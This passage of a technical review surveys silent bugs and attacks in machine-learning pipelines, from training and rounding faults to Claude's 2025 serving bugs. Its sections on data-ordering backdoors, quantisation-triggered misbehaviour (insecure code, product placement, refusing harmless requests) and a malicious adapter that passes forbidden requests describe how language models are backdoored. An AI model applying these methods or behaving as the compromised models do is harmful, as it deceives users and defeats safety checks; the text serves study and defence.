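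If the optimizer was Adam, a constant difference in scale would have cancelled out, because m and √v would shrink by the same factor. But clipping shrinks only the gradients above the limit, each by a different factor, so the averages on different GPUs would still differ.

Loss and accuracy looked normal throughout, probably because each GPU kept using its own copy and the pieces of the big layers on that GPU adapted to it. The differences between copies matter only when someone merges the pieces into a single file, for example to release the model, because one copy then has to work with all the pieces.

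The developers took 10 days to notice the bug, and they found it only because they were investigating another error. In 10 days, 384 GPUs provide about 92,000 GPU-hours of computing. Jiang and colleagues write in their introduction that diagnosing and resolving the problem took 12 days, but in their case study they write that merging the weights and limiting the damage took 9 more days. These figures may cover different parts of the work.

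To measure the harm, Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model. Merging the copies after 2,000 training steps raised the loss on test data by 2.7%, and merging them after 4,000 steps raised it by 4.7%. The damage grew over the test, but the test was too short to show how large it became in BLOOM.

An input adversary could not have created the bug. At most, they might have sped up the drift by contributing text that produced unusually large gradients, which would have made the program clip more often.

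Amazon's engineers found a related fault in 2026. When they split the layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash across eight GPUs, some normalisation weights received eight times their proper gradient, because the program summed the GPUs' contributions and then summed the totals again. Adam would largely cancel a constant factor of eight. But the error also increases the overall gradient length used for clipping, so the program could shrink the gradients of other weights too.

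Updates can also be lost on a single machine. Jiang and colleagues mention a program that created its optimizer before it finished transforming the model, so the optimizer had the wrong list of weights to update. In another case, PyTorch's compiler, which speeds up programs by rewriting them, lacked a check. As a result, the whole model could stop updating if a developer made it predict once without calculating gradients, for example to test it.

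### Updates too small to store

While testing training software at Amazon, Wen and colleagues examined a run that stored its weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and updated them with a variant of Adam at a learning rate of 0.000005. Of the sampled weights that a step should have changed, 92% kept their old value, yet the loss looked normal.

Rounding explains this. A bfloat16 number has eight binary digits of precision, so there are 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A weight near 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. An update must cover at least half that gap, or 0.00006, to reach the next value. Adam's step is about as large as the learning rate, 0.000005, which is about a twelfth of that, so the computer rounds the sum back to the old weight.

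The gaps are narrower for smaller weights. Between 1/1,024 and 1/512, half a gap is 0.0000038, so a step of 0.000005 changes the weight. Between 1/512 and 1/256, half a gap is 0.0000076, so the same step is lost to rounding. The step therefore leaves nearly every weight larger than 1/512, or about 0.002, unchanged.

How many weights this affects depends on their sizes, which Wen and colleagues do not give. Developers often start a language model with weights that follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.02. For such weights, the calculation gives the following:

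| Format | Weights above this size ignore a step of 0.000005 | Share of weights that stay put |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.002 | 92% |
| binary16 | 0.016 | 43% |
| binary32 | 128 | 0% |

The exact match with Amazon's 92% may be partly luck, because training changes the spread of the weights and many of Adam's steps are smaller than the learning rate. But it shows that rounding alone can produce a loss of this size.

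The lost steps do not add up. A thousand steps of 0.000005 in the same direction should move a weight of 0.02 by 0.005, a quarter of its value. But each step starts from the stored weight, so the computer rounds each one away. Developers can avoid this by keeping a second copy of the weights in binary32, updating that copy and rounding it to bfloat16 only for the other calculations. The extra copy needs twice as much memory as the bfloat16 weights, though developers store weights in bfloat16 to save memory.

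The loss can fall anyway, because the small weights still move. Learning rates this low are also typical of further training, where the model starts out good. Its owner might then conclude that the model had little to learn from the new data. Wen and colleagues don't report how much worse the finished model was.

In Malheur, the malware-grouping program, rounding to binary32 apparently moved no samples to a different group. Rounding has more effect here partly because the format is 65,536 times coarser than binary32. It also happens more often, since Malheur rounds a value once, while a training program rounds its weights after every step and depends on changes much smaller than the weights.

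### A race in the embedding table

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a bug that depended on timing. It occurred at ByteDance, in a model that handles both text and images. Such models keep an embedding table, with a row of numbers for each token in their vocabulary. During training, the program calculates a gradient for every token in the batch and adds it to the gradient of that token's row.

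A GPU does this with many threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time. If two threads change the same number at once, the result can depend on which finishes first, a fault called a race. Suppose a number is 0, and one thread should add 2 to it and another should add 3. If both read the 0 before either writes, they write 2 and 3, and the final value is whichever was written last, when it should be 5.

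The faulty PyTorch code had been in use for about seven years. PyTorch used it only when a GPU had 3,072 or fewer tokens to look up, and it failed only on rare patterns of tokens. In ByteDance's run, on about a thousand GPUs, it corrupted a few numbers on one GPU. The optimizer wrote them into a row of the embedding table, and at the next step the program read the damaged row and spread the error to other GPUs.

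The faulty run first differed from a correct one at step 3,081, where the loss, which was more than 4, was off by only 0.00001. Later an automatic alert flagged an unusual gradient. Expert developers then spent five days switching settings and replacing code without finding the cause. Each time they repeated the run, the symptoms appeared at a different step and in a different layer. Zhou and colleagues reduced the search to about 15 minutes by comparing a faulty run with a correct one bit by bit.

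Input alone might trigger the race. The batch determines how many tokens a GPU looks up and which ones. The rare patterns probably involve repeated tokens, since two threads then need the same row. An input adversary could contribute short texts full of repetition and hope that they end up together on one GPU.

This attack would be hard in practice. Many programs pack short texts together until every batch has the same length, in which case the developer's settings determine whether a GPU stays under 3,072 tokens. Shuffling also mixes the adversary's texts with other people's. Even if the batches come out as the adversary wants, the threads still have to collide, and the adversary does not control their timing.

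The adversary also could not choose what the wrong value would be, so the most likely result is a little random noise in a few rows. Large training runs may produce such noise without an adversary. Zhou and colleagues note that a program performs the same operation millions of times in a run, which gives a race many chances to occur by accident.

ByteDance's engineers took eight days to find another race by hand in similar embedding code. A third fault, which took five days, came from code that assumed contiguous memory, much like the bug that froze Simon's encoder.

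### The same data in a different order

SGD can go wrong even if the program applies every update correctly, because the result depends on the order of the data. Suppose a model is a single number that starts at 0, and each sample moves it halfway towards the sample's value. With three samples of 0 and three of 10, the best answer is the average, 5. If the zeros come first, the model stays at 0, then moves to 5, 7.5 and finally 8.75. If the tens come first, it ends at 1.09. Smaller steps weaken the effect, and random order usually prevents a long run of similar samples.

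Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) turned this into an attack in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. Their attacker does not change the pictures, text or labels, and only chooses which data the model trains on at each step. This requires code somewhere between the stored data and the model, such as in the operating system, a disk, the storage software or the part of the program that picks random samples. The attacker is therefore a supplier adversary or someone who has broken into one of these systems.

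The attacker does not need to see the model. During the first epoch, which is one pass through the data, the attack code lets all the data through, records it and trains a small substitute model. From then on, it sorts the data by the substitute's loss on each item. It can put the items with the lowest loss first or last, or alternate between the two ends of the list.

Shumailov and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. Reordering keeps the batches intact and changes only their sequence. Reshuffling sorts individual samples and fills new batches from the sorted list, so each batch contains samples that the model finds about equally hard. Both use every sample once per epoch. The team tested them on small pictures in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) and 100 categories (CIFAR-100) and on news articles sorted by topic (AGNews). The table gives the best accuracy that each model reached on test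 data, as a range over four sorting orders:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reordering, batches fixed after the first epoch | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Reordering, new batches every epoch | 89.4–90.3% | 72.4–74.9% | 90.1–91.0% |
| Reshuffling, data fixed after the first epoch | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |
| Reshuffling, new data every epoch | 10.6–35.2% | 56.6–62.4% | 49.7–88.5% |

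Shumailov and colleagues report that the image models performed best in the first epoch, before the reshuffling attack began, and then did about as well as random guessing.

The evidence for reordering is weaker. It lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by about 11 or 12 percentage points when the attacker kept reusing the batches from the first epoch, but only by about one point or less when the batches were new each time. Reusing the batches also meant that the model saw the same random crops and rotations in every epoch, instead of a slightly different version of each picture. Much of the damage may come from this lack of variety rather than the order. On news articles, reordering made almost no difference, whether the batches were reused or new.

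A short attack can have a lasting effect. The team trained a model normally, changed the order of the data only in the tenth epoch, and then returned to random order. In the worst case, when every batch contained a single category, the model had not fully recovered 90 epochs later. Sorting whole batches from low to high loss in that epoch left it 3% behind at epoch 100.

The single-category result also suggests that a mistake could do similar harm. Datasets often come sorted by category, and a program that doesn't shuffle them would feed the model one category at a time.

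### Clean pictures that plant a backdoor

Spoiling a model is easier than teaching it something specific. To do the latter, Shumailov and colleagues relied on the fact that the optimizer receives only a batch's gradient. Two batches with the same gradient change the model in the same way, whatever pictures they contain.

The attacker first makes some poisoned pictures, for example by adding a pattern to photos and labelling them all as ships, and calculates the gradient they would produce. The model never receives these pictures. Instead, the attacker searches the genuine dataset for a batch whose gradient is as close as possible to the poisoned one:

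minimise ‖∇L(poisoned batch) − ∇L(clean batch)‖²

Suppose a model has two weights and the poisoned batch has the gradient (2, −1). A clean batch with the gradient (1, 1) would move the second weight the wrong way. A clean batch with the gradient (2.2, −0.8) is only 0.28 away from the poisoned gradient, so it would change the model in almost the way the attacker wants. Finding the best batch would take far too long, so the team drew 300 random batches and used the one with the closest gradient. They got the best results by leaving up to 30% of each batch as ordinary random data.

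A close match may not exist. If every clean gradient has the form (x, 2x), the nearest the attacker can get to (1, 1) is (0.6, 1.2). Larger datasets help the attacker because they offer more batches to choose from.

The team tested this on a CIFAR-10 model that had already trained normally for 10 epochs. They used two trigger patterns, one of nine white lines and one that resembles a flag, each of which alters about 30% of the picture. The table shows the results for batches of 32 pictures:

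| Training data | Trigger | Triggered pictures that get the attacker's label | Accuracy on normal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clean batches | None | 10.9% | 79.6% |
| Pictures with the trigger added | Added to the data | 99.7% | 73.3% |
| Chosen clean batches, attacker can read the model | Flag | 91.0% | 78.5% |
| Chosen clean batches, attacker uses a substitute | Flag | 56.3% | 80.2% |
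| Chosen clean batches, attacker can read the model | White lines | 33.9% | 78.0% |
| Chosen clean batches, attacker uses a substitute | White lines | 17.6% | 80.8% |

The flag result for an attacker who can read the model is remarkable because the model never saw the trigger during training. The result varied with the label the attacker chose, with a standard deviation of 13 points. With a substitute model and white lines, the attack barely beat the 10% expected by chance. By comparison, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss code achieved 99% with a single-pixel trigger.

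In another test, the attacker wanted the wrong label for just one picture. Two of the four models gave that label after 3 to 5 chosen batches, while another needed about 50. None lost more than 10% of its accuracy.

To create these backdoors, the attacker picks some samples repeatedly and leaves others out, so the model no longer sees each sample once per epoch. Shumailov and colleagues describe the backdoors as the result of changing only the order of the data, which is therefore not quite accurate. Someone who counted how often each picture reached the model could notice the repeats and omissions, but the count would not reveal reordering or reshuffling.

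Most input adversaries cannot carry out these attacks, because the program shuffles their samples with everyone else's. A program that learns from samples in the order they arrive is more exposed, because a contributor can choose when to send each one, though they still cannot control what other people send.

As a defence, Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness that selects their batches comes from. A developer can fix the starting value of the random number generator, work out on another machine which samples each batch should contain, and compare that list with the one from the actual run. But if the attack code is in the disk or the operating system, the program may request the right samples and receive different ones. The developer must then compare the data that reach the model, for example by using a short fingerprint calculated from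 each sample.

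## Models changed by being stored, converted or loaded

Once the optimizer has set the weights, other software saves them, converts them to new formats and loads them again. The training data is also converted on its way into the program. A fault in any of these steps can change the weights or the data even if the cost function and the optimizer work correctly. An attacker can also prepare a model so that a correct conversion makes it harmful.

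### Two numbers that become one

In 2016, Stevens and colleagues found a conversion fault in scikit-learn and NumPy, the Python library that scikit-learn uses to store tables of numbers. A NumPy table normally holds one type of number, such as whole numbers or floating-point numbers. If a programmer passes in a plain list without declaring a type, NumPy assigns one by rules that Stevens and colleagues call undocumented. For some lists it assigns "object", a catch-all type that keeps every item in its original form.

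Before predicting, scikit-learn checked that the new data had the same type as the training data. In the team's demonstration, both tables had the type "object", so both passed the check regardless of the kinds of numbers they contained. Converting very large numbers then lost digits. The team trained a linear regression, which fits a straight line, on the data. When the training data held floating-point numbers instead of whole numbers, the coefficients that set the line's slope changed drastically, and the model made wrong predictions.

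Converting training data to binary64 can erase the slope a model should learn. Binary64 can hold 2⁵³, which is 9,007,199,254,740,992, but 2⁵³ + 1 needs one binary digit too many, so the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. Suppose the training data are these two values, with labels 0 and 1. The line through them has a slope of 1. After the conversion both values are the same, so the usual formula for the slope gives 0/0, which is NaN. A program that instead picks the flattest of the lines that fit equally well gets a slope of 0 and predicts 0.5 for everything.

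With a third sample, 2⁵³ + 2 with the label 2, the fault is harder to notice because the result is no longer NaN. The conversion leaves the values 2⁵³, 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.75 instead of the correct 1, even if all later arithmetic is exact.

The rounding changes the value by about one part in 9 quadrillion, far less than the rounding in Malheur that moved no samples. It matters here because the regression depends on the differences between samples, and the error is as large as those differences. Real data can contain numbers this large: times in nanoseconds since 1970 are now around 1.8 × 10¹⁸, where binary64 can hold only multiples of 256. A programmer can avoid the problem by subtracting the smallest value while the data are still whole numbers, which leaves 0, 1 and 2 in the example.

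An attacker who controls the input could exploit the fault only in a program that accepts huge numbers and builds its tables from lists without declaring a type. Stevens and colleagues classify it as a bug in model representation, but in this demonstration the digits were lost from the training data, so the slope was already wrong before the model could be stored.

### Matrices loaded the wrong way round

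Wen and colleagues at Amazon found a fault that changed the model itself. It affected gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI language model whose weights anyone can download. The model contains 32 experts, sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. When the training software loaded the weights, it swapped the rows and columns of one matrix in every expert.

A matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) turns the input (1, 0) into (1, 3). With its rows and columns swapped, it turns the same input into (1, 2). Swapping the rows and columns of a two-by-three matrix would make it three-by-two, and a shape check would fail. The swapped matrices in gpt-oss-20b are square, so their shape stayed the same and a shape check could not catch the swap.

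Training started at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 for a correct load. A loss of 1.48 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 23%, while 17.08 corresponds to about one in 26 million. Guessing evenly among 200,000 tokens, roughly the size of this model's vocabulary, would give a loss of 12.2, so the damaged model was worse than random guessing. Its loss still fell during training, and the run passed Amazon's convergence checks, which test whether training follows its settings and stays stable but do not check the value of the loss. Someone who knew what the loss should be would have seen the problem at the first step, but it could not be seen from the direction of the curve alone.

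Two of Amazon's other checks were also poorly suited to catching this fault. One fills every weight with NaN before loading, so that any weight the software skips remains NaN, but here the software skipped none. The other trains for one step at a learning rate of 0, exports the model and compares it with the original file. The files match if the export software swaps the matrices back. An AI agent that runs the checks found the fault by reading the conversion code, and a comparison of one training step with a separate implementation of the model confirmed it.

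Ten of the 61 problems in the study arose in converting models, and five of those were silent. Some conversions dropped parts of a model. For example, two frameworks left a table out of the exported version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. New models often use new weight formats and components, and conversion software that has no rule for one of them may drop it, misread it or misname it.

Five more problems, all silent, occurred when training resumed from a saved state. In one, the optimizer of GLM-5.3-Flash did not restore its count of completed steps. The loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while uninterrupted runs differed from one another by at most 0.02%.

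Adam uses the step count to scale up its running averages early in training. If the count restarts at 0 but the averages are kept, Adam scales up averages that are already the right size. With the usual settings, the first step multiplies m by 10 and v by 1,000, so each weight changes by only 10/√1,000, or about 0.32, of the proper amount. The changes stay below a third of their proper size for roughly the first hundred steps.

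These faults were accidents, and an input adversary could not cause them. A supplier adversary could hide a similar fault in conversion software, which often comes from a different team than the training framework. But swapping matrices damages the whole model, so it is a poor way to teach a particular behaviour, and an attacker has much finer control with compression.

### How one compressed model can have many originals

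Developers compress large language models by storing each weight in fewer bits, a step called quantisation. Many people depend on it to run models on their own computers. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) built models that behave well at full precision and badly after compression. The attack works because compression rounds many different models to the same result, not because the compression software has a bug.

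The simpler methods split the weights into blocks and divide the weights in each block by the block's largest absolute value. They then round each result to the nearest value in a fixed list. Suppose the list is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a block has the weights 0.8, 0.3, −0.35 and 0.1. Dividing by 0.8 and rounding gives 1, 0.5, −0.5 and 0. To use the model, the software multiplies these by 0.8 and gets 0.8, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.

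The second weight did not have to be 0.30 to become 0.4. Any value between 0.2 and 0.6 would have done so. In general, if s is the largest weight in the block and α_j is the list value that a weight rounds to, the weight w can move freely within this interval:

s(α_{j−1} + α_j)/2 < w < s(α_j + α_{j+1})/2

The third weight can likewise move between −0.6 and −0.2, and the fourth between −0.2 and 0.2. The compressed block stays the same as long as the largest weight remains at 0.8 and the others stay in their intervals. Gaps like these also caused small updates to vanish in bfloat16.

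An attacker can use this freedom to hide a behaviour. Suppose the four weights belong to a classifier that labels a film review positive if its score is above 0. A negative review has the features (0, 2, 1, 0), and the attacker wants the compressed model to label it positive.

| Model | Weights | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, full precision | 0.8, 0.30, −0.35, 0.1 | 0.25 | Positive |
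| Repaired, full precision | 0.8, 0.21, −0.59, 0.1 | −0.17 | Negative |
| Either one, compressed | 0.8, 0.4, −0.4, 0 | 0.4 | Positive |

The attack on language models has the same three stages. The attacker first trains the model to misbehave and then calculates the interval for every weight. Finally, they train the bad behaviour away with projected gradient descent, which moves any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest edge. Keeping the weights within their intervals guarantees that the compressed model still misbehaves, but the intervals may be too narrow for the full-precision model to learn to behave well, so Egashira and colleagues had to test whether it did.

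### What compression brought out

The team tested three kinds of bad behaviour. Some models wrote code with security flaws, some worked the name McDonald's into their answers, and some refused harmless requests. The table shows results for a common 8-bit method.

| Model | Measure | Original | Altered, full precision | Altered, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b | Secure code | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
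| Phi-2 | Secure code | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemma-2b | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0% | 0.1% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-2b | Refusals of harmless requests | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9% |

The secure-code results are the most troubling because, at full precision, the altered models wrote safer code than the originals, which would have given a user comparing them a reason to choose the altered one. The security scores cover only four types of flaw in Python code, so they do not mean that 97% of all the code the compressed StarCoder-3b writes is insecure. Scores on general tests of knowledge and programming changed much less, so an ordinary benchmark of the compressed model would probably not expose the attack either.

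Without the intervals, removing the bad behaviour from StarCoder-1b also removed it from the compressed version. Keeping to the intervals added only 18 minutes to a training stage that otherwise took 66.

Models with larger weights gave the attacker wider intervals to work within. If the largest weight in the example were 1.6 instead of 0.8, every interval would be twice as wide. Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder-1b, and its intervals are almost twice as wide. The gap between full-precision and compressed security scores reached about 80 percentage points for Phi-2, compared with about 56 for StarCoder-1b.

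In this attack, a malicious supplier publishes the full-precision model and waits for others to compress it. The supplier needs no access to the user's computer and no special input to trigger the behaviour.

### Formats that choose their own scale

The 2024 attack did not cover formats that adapt to each model. The most widely used of these are the k-quants, a group of compression methods for GGUF files, which store models for llama.cpp and ollama. A k-quant searches for the scale that best fits each small group of weights. Changing one weight can change the scale, and therefore how the other weights in the group are rounded, so an attacker cannot calculate exact intervals.

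In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed that estimates are enough. They let each weight move only between its original value and its compressed value. In the earlier example, the weight 0.30 becomes 0.40, so it could move between those two values. They also froze the weights that most affect the scales. With those scales unchanged, about 80% of the weights kept their compressed value.

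With one 5-bit format, freezing raised the share of answers in which the compressed Llama-3.1-8B mentioned McDonald's from 1.7% to 84.6%. The share of secure code fell from 99.9% at full precision to 20.0% in a 4-bit format. When the team targeted nine formats at once, the share of secure code ranged from 11.3% to 44.4%, depending on which format the user chose.

The method only partly worked on other kinds of compression. With GPTQ, which uses sample data to reduce rounding errors, the share of code that was secure fell from 96.0% to 42.6% in a small Qwen model, but the McDonald's attack reached only 1.1%. A complicated format can therefore make these attacks harder, but it doesn't reliably prevent them.

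Volunteers often compress a published model into a GGUF file and upload it for others. The volunteer may mean no harm, and the people who download the file may never see the full-precision version that an inspector would have approved.

Attacks have since become stronger. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) keeps the two training stages, one to add the harmful behaviour and one to remove it at full precision, but changes the training method. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) compared this newer attack with the 2024 one on Gemma-2-2B. The compressed model mentioned McDonald's in 99% of answers with the newer attack and 38% with the older one. It refused 100% of harmless requests with the newer attack and 11% with the older one.

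### A trusted model with a harmful add-on

This kind of attack is possible even when the main model comes from a trusted source. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) altered only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for a task. The user compresses the trusted model and adds the adapter at full precision.

Compression changes the trusted model's weights slightly, so the same text produces slightly different numbers inside it. Li and colleagues trained the adapter to react to this difference. They used the same inputs with the model compressed and uncompressed, and trained the adapter to produce the harmful answer only when the model was compressed and the input was on a chosen topic. An attacker cannot know which compression method a user will choose, so the researchers trained the adapter with five.

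One adapter was supposed to label requests as safe or unsafe. The attack aimed to make it label requests from a forbidden category, such as controlled drugs, as safe. At full precision, the altered adapter did this for 7.33% of such requests, the same rate as the genuine one. After compression to a common 4-bit format, the rate was 70.67% for the altered adapter and 7.67% for the genuine one. Across the five methods, the altered adapter's rate ranged from 47.67% to 94.00%.

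A user could sometimes have noticed the attack by testing the compressed system. Under one compression method, a malicious adapter that chose which function a program should call scored 84.90% on ordinary requests, compared with 98.81% for the genuine adapter.

Li and colleagues recommend such a test. The user runs the same labelled questions with and without compression and counts, for each group of questions, the answers that change from right to wrong. Separate counts are needed because a total can hide the damage. If 20 of 1,000 questions concern drugs and compression makes 14 of those answers wrong, overall accuracy falls by only 1.4 percentage points, but the failure rate in that group is 70%. The test has to include questions on the attacker's chosen topic, and the user must repeat it after any change in the compression settings.

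### Repairing a model before or after compression

The simplest defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before compressing them. It probably works because the attack leaves many weights close to the edges of their intervals. In the film-review example, the repaired weight of 0.21 is only 0.01 above the edge at 0.2. If noise pushes it below the edge, it becomes 0 after compression instead of 0.4.

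The amount of noise matters. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised secure code in the compressed Phi-2 from 18.5% to 97.5%. A tenth as much noise raised it only to 32.6%, while ten times as much ruined the model's ability to program. Their 2025 tests on GGUF showed that the right amount differs between models. Llama-3.1-8B needed only 0.0001, and 0.001 noticeably harmed it. Someone who does not know what the attack does cannot easily tell when the noise is enough.

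More elaborate defences appeared in 2026. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) presents QVec, which adjusts the weights to counteract the shift that compression causes. In one 8-bit test, QVec cut mentions of McDonald's from 92.9% to 0.07%, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 39.3% to 38.2%. In tests by Seo and colleagues, QVec lowered MMLU scores by 5 to 11 points. They applied it at the same strength to every model, which may explain part of the difference.

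Their own defence, ReQOR, corrects the model after compression. Using 50 harmless prompts, it gives the full-precision and compressed versions of each part of the model the same input and finds the main directions in which their outputs differ. It then adds a correction that restores the full-precision output in those directions.

Seo and colleagues also tested the defences on an attack from May 2026 that puts a few extremely large weights into a model. In the film-review example, raising the largest weight from 0.8 to 8 would widen the interval around 0 so that it ran from −2 to 2, and compression would then turn the other three weights into 0. An attacker can use this to set chosen weights to 0. The table compares the defences, including QuantGuard, which changes the direction in which individual weights round. The last column gives the average over the eight set-ups in which the attack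 worked.

| Defence | Contrastive attack: compressed Qwen2.5-3B mentions McDonald's | Large-weight attack: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Noise of 0.001 | 0% | 58.7% |
| QVec | 0% | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 0% | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, small correction | 0% | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, full correction | 0% | 0.3% |

Every defence stopped the attack that relies on narrow intervals, but only ReQOR did much against the attack that uses large weights. Seo and colleagues suggest that changing the rounding is not enough when the attack has distorted the scale. Adding noise is probably not enough either, because the noise is tiny compared with the widened intervals.

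ReQOR also has drawbacks. The full correction raised the average size of a compressed model from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, though the small one raised it only to 2.90 GiB. The user also needs the full-precision model, which someone who downloaded only a compressed file does not have. Seo and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the model to show little difference on harmless prompts.

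### Files that run code when they open

Loading a model file can also run malicious code on the computer. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) explains that some common formats store only weights, while others store whole program objects, and rebuilding these objects can run code from the file. Pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, allows this by design, and its documentation warns against opening files from untrusted sources. Several ways of saving models still depend on Pickle, including some in PyTorch.

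Frameworks offer safer settings for loading models, such as PyTorch's option to load only weights and Keras's safe mode. Digregorio and colleagues warn that such settings do not always prevent an attack and can create a false sense of security. A vulnerability made public in early 2025, CVE-2025-1550, let a file in Keras's supposedly safe format run any code while safe mode was on. The attack exploited the way Keras finds and builds the components that a file names. Another vulnerability, CVE-2025-9906, let a file switch safe mode off while Keras was loading it.

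After the 2025 disclosure, Hugging Face added detection rules for the first vulnerability, but other scanners on its site that look for known attacks still missed it weeks later. Digregorio and colleagues instead monitor what a model does to the computer as it loads, because loading normally involves only a few kinds of file access. Their tool raises an alarm if, for example, a model being loaded from a local file tries to contact a remote server. In tests on 77,974 public models and 31 demonstration attacks, they observed no missed attacks and no false alarms.

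An attacker who can run code during loading has little need for subtler methods. Files that hold only weights reduce this risk, but users must then get the code for the model's structure from somewhere else and trust that too. A tool that monitors the computer for attacks also would not detect a model altered to misbehave after compression, because the misbehavior comes from the weights alone.

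## Correct models that give wrong predictions

A model that has been stored and converted correctly can still give wrong answers if the code that runs it has a bug. That code uses the model's scores to pick an answer, and it often rearranges the calculations for speed or processes several users' requests together. Mistakes in it are hard to notice because new inputs usually come without correct answers to compare against.

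### NaN at a decision

An object detector that reports an object only if its score is above 0.5 will not report a pedestrian whose score is NaN, because NaN > 0.5 is false (a suppressed output). A detector that instead discards objects with a score of 0.5 or less would keep the pedestrian, because NaN ≤ 0.5 is also false. The two detectors give the same results for every ordinary number, so only a test with a NaN score can reveal the difference.

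A classifier with several classes usually picks the one with the highest score. A simple search takes the first score as the best so far and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. With the scores [NaN, 0.9, 0.05], the search starts from NaN, and no number compares as larger than NaN, so the search returns the first class, although the second has a score of 0.9. With [0.9, NaN, 0.05], the same search skips the NaN and correctly returns the first class.

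This can happen even if the stored model contains no NaN. Many classifiers turn raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the raw scores are 5, 12 and 1 and the program works in binary16, e¹² is about 163,000 and overflows to infinity. The total is then also infinite, so the probabilities are 0, NaN and 0. The search returns the first class, although the second had by far the highest raw score. Programs normally prevent the overflow by first subtracting the largest score from every score, which leaves −7, 0 and −11 here and does not change the correct probabilities. If a program lacks this step, an input adversary only has to find an input that makes a raw score large enough for its exponential to overflow.

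### How a language model picks the next token

A language model makes a choice like this for every token it writes. It gives each token in its vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it draws a token at random, and more probable tokens come up more often.

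Programs usually exclude unlikely tokens from the draw to avoid nonsense. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens from the most probable down until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.99.

Suppose a model has to continue "2 + 2 =" and gives "4" a probability of 97%, "5" 2% and "3" 1%. With a top-p threshold of 0.99, the program keeps "4" and "5" and writes "4" about 98% of the time. If a bug removes "4" from the candidates, only "5" and "3" are left, so the program is wrong every time even though the model's probabilities were right.

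### Three bugs in the software that runs Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's language model Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs that engineers eventually found in the software that runs the model.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for texts of up to a million tokens. At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers sent more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic does not explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests.

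Misrouting even a small share of requests can affect many users. If every message had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 50 messages would have a 33% chance of at least one error. In fact, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected more than others, because the router tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

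On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its servers with TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

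The third bug made the program overlook good tokens. It goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model calculated probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, moved some operations to binary32 because the chip handles that format faster. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as the most probable used slightly different numbers. Suppose one operation records the highest probability as 0.5012, and another keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second operation uses the bfloat16 value, which rounds to 0.5, it drops the most probable token. Anthropic added a workaround.

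In late August 2025, the company rewrote this code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. This exposed a different fault that the workaround had been hiding by accident. To save time, the program used an approximate search for the most probable tokens, which should make mistakes only among the least probable ones. After compilation, its results were occasionally wrong altogether, though this happened only with some batch sizes and some model set-ups. The fault could also come and go depending on unrelated operations or whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

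Anthropic confirmed the search fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, though its engineers could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4. They switched to an exact search, which had become fast enough to use. The company does not report what share of requests either TPU bug affected.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and releases them to small groups first. These checks did not show the decline that users reported. The company says this is partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a stray word does not always make the final answer wrong.

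Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and a bug then ruins 0.8% of its answers. The expected score falls to about 79.4%. But the score's standard error, the typical size of its random variation, is about 1.3 percentage points, so the drop would be indistinguishable from chance.

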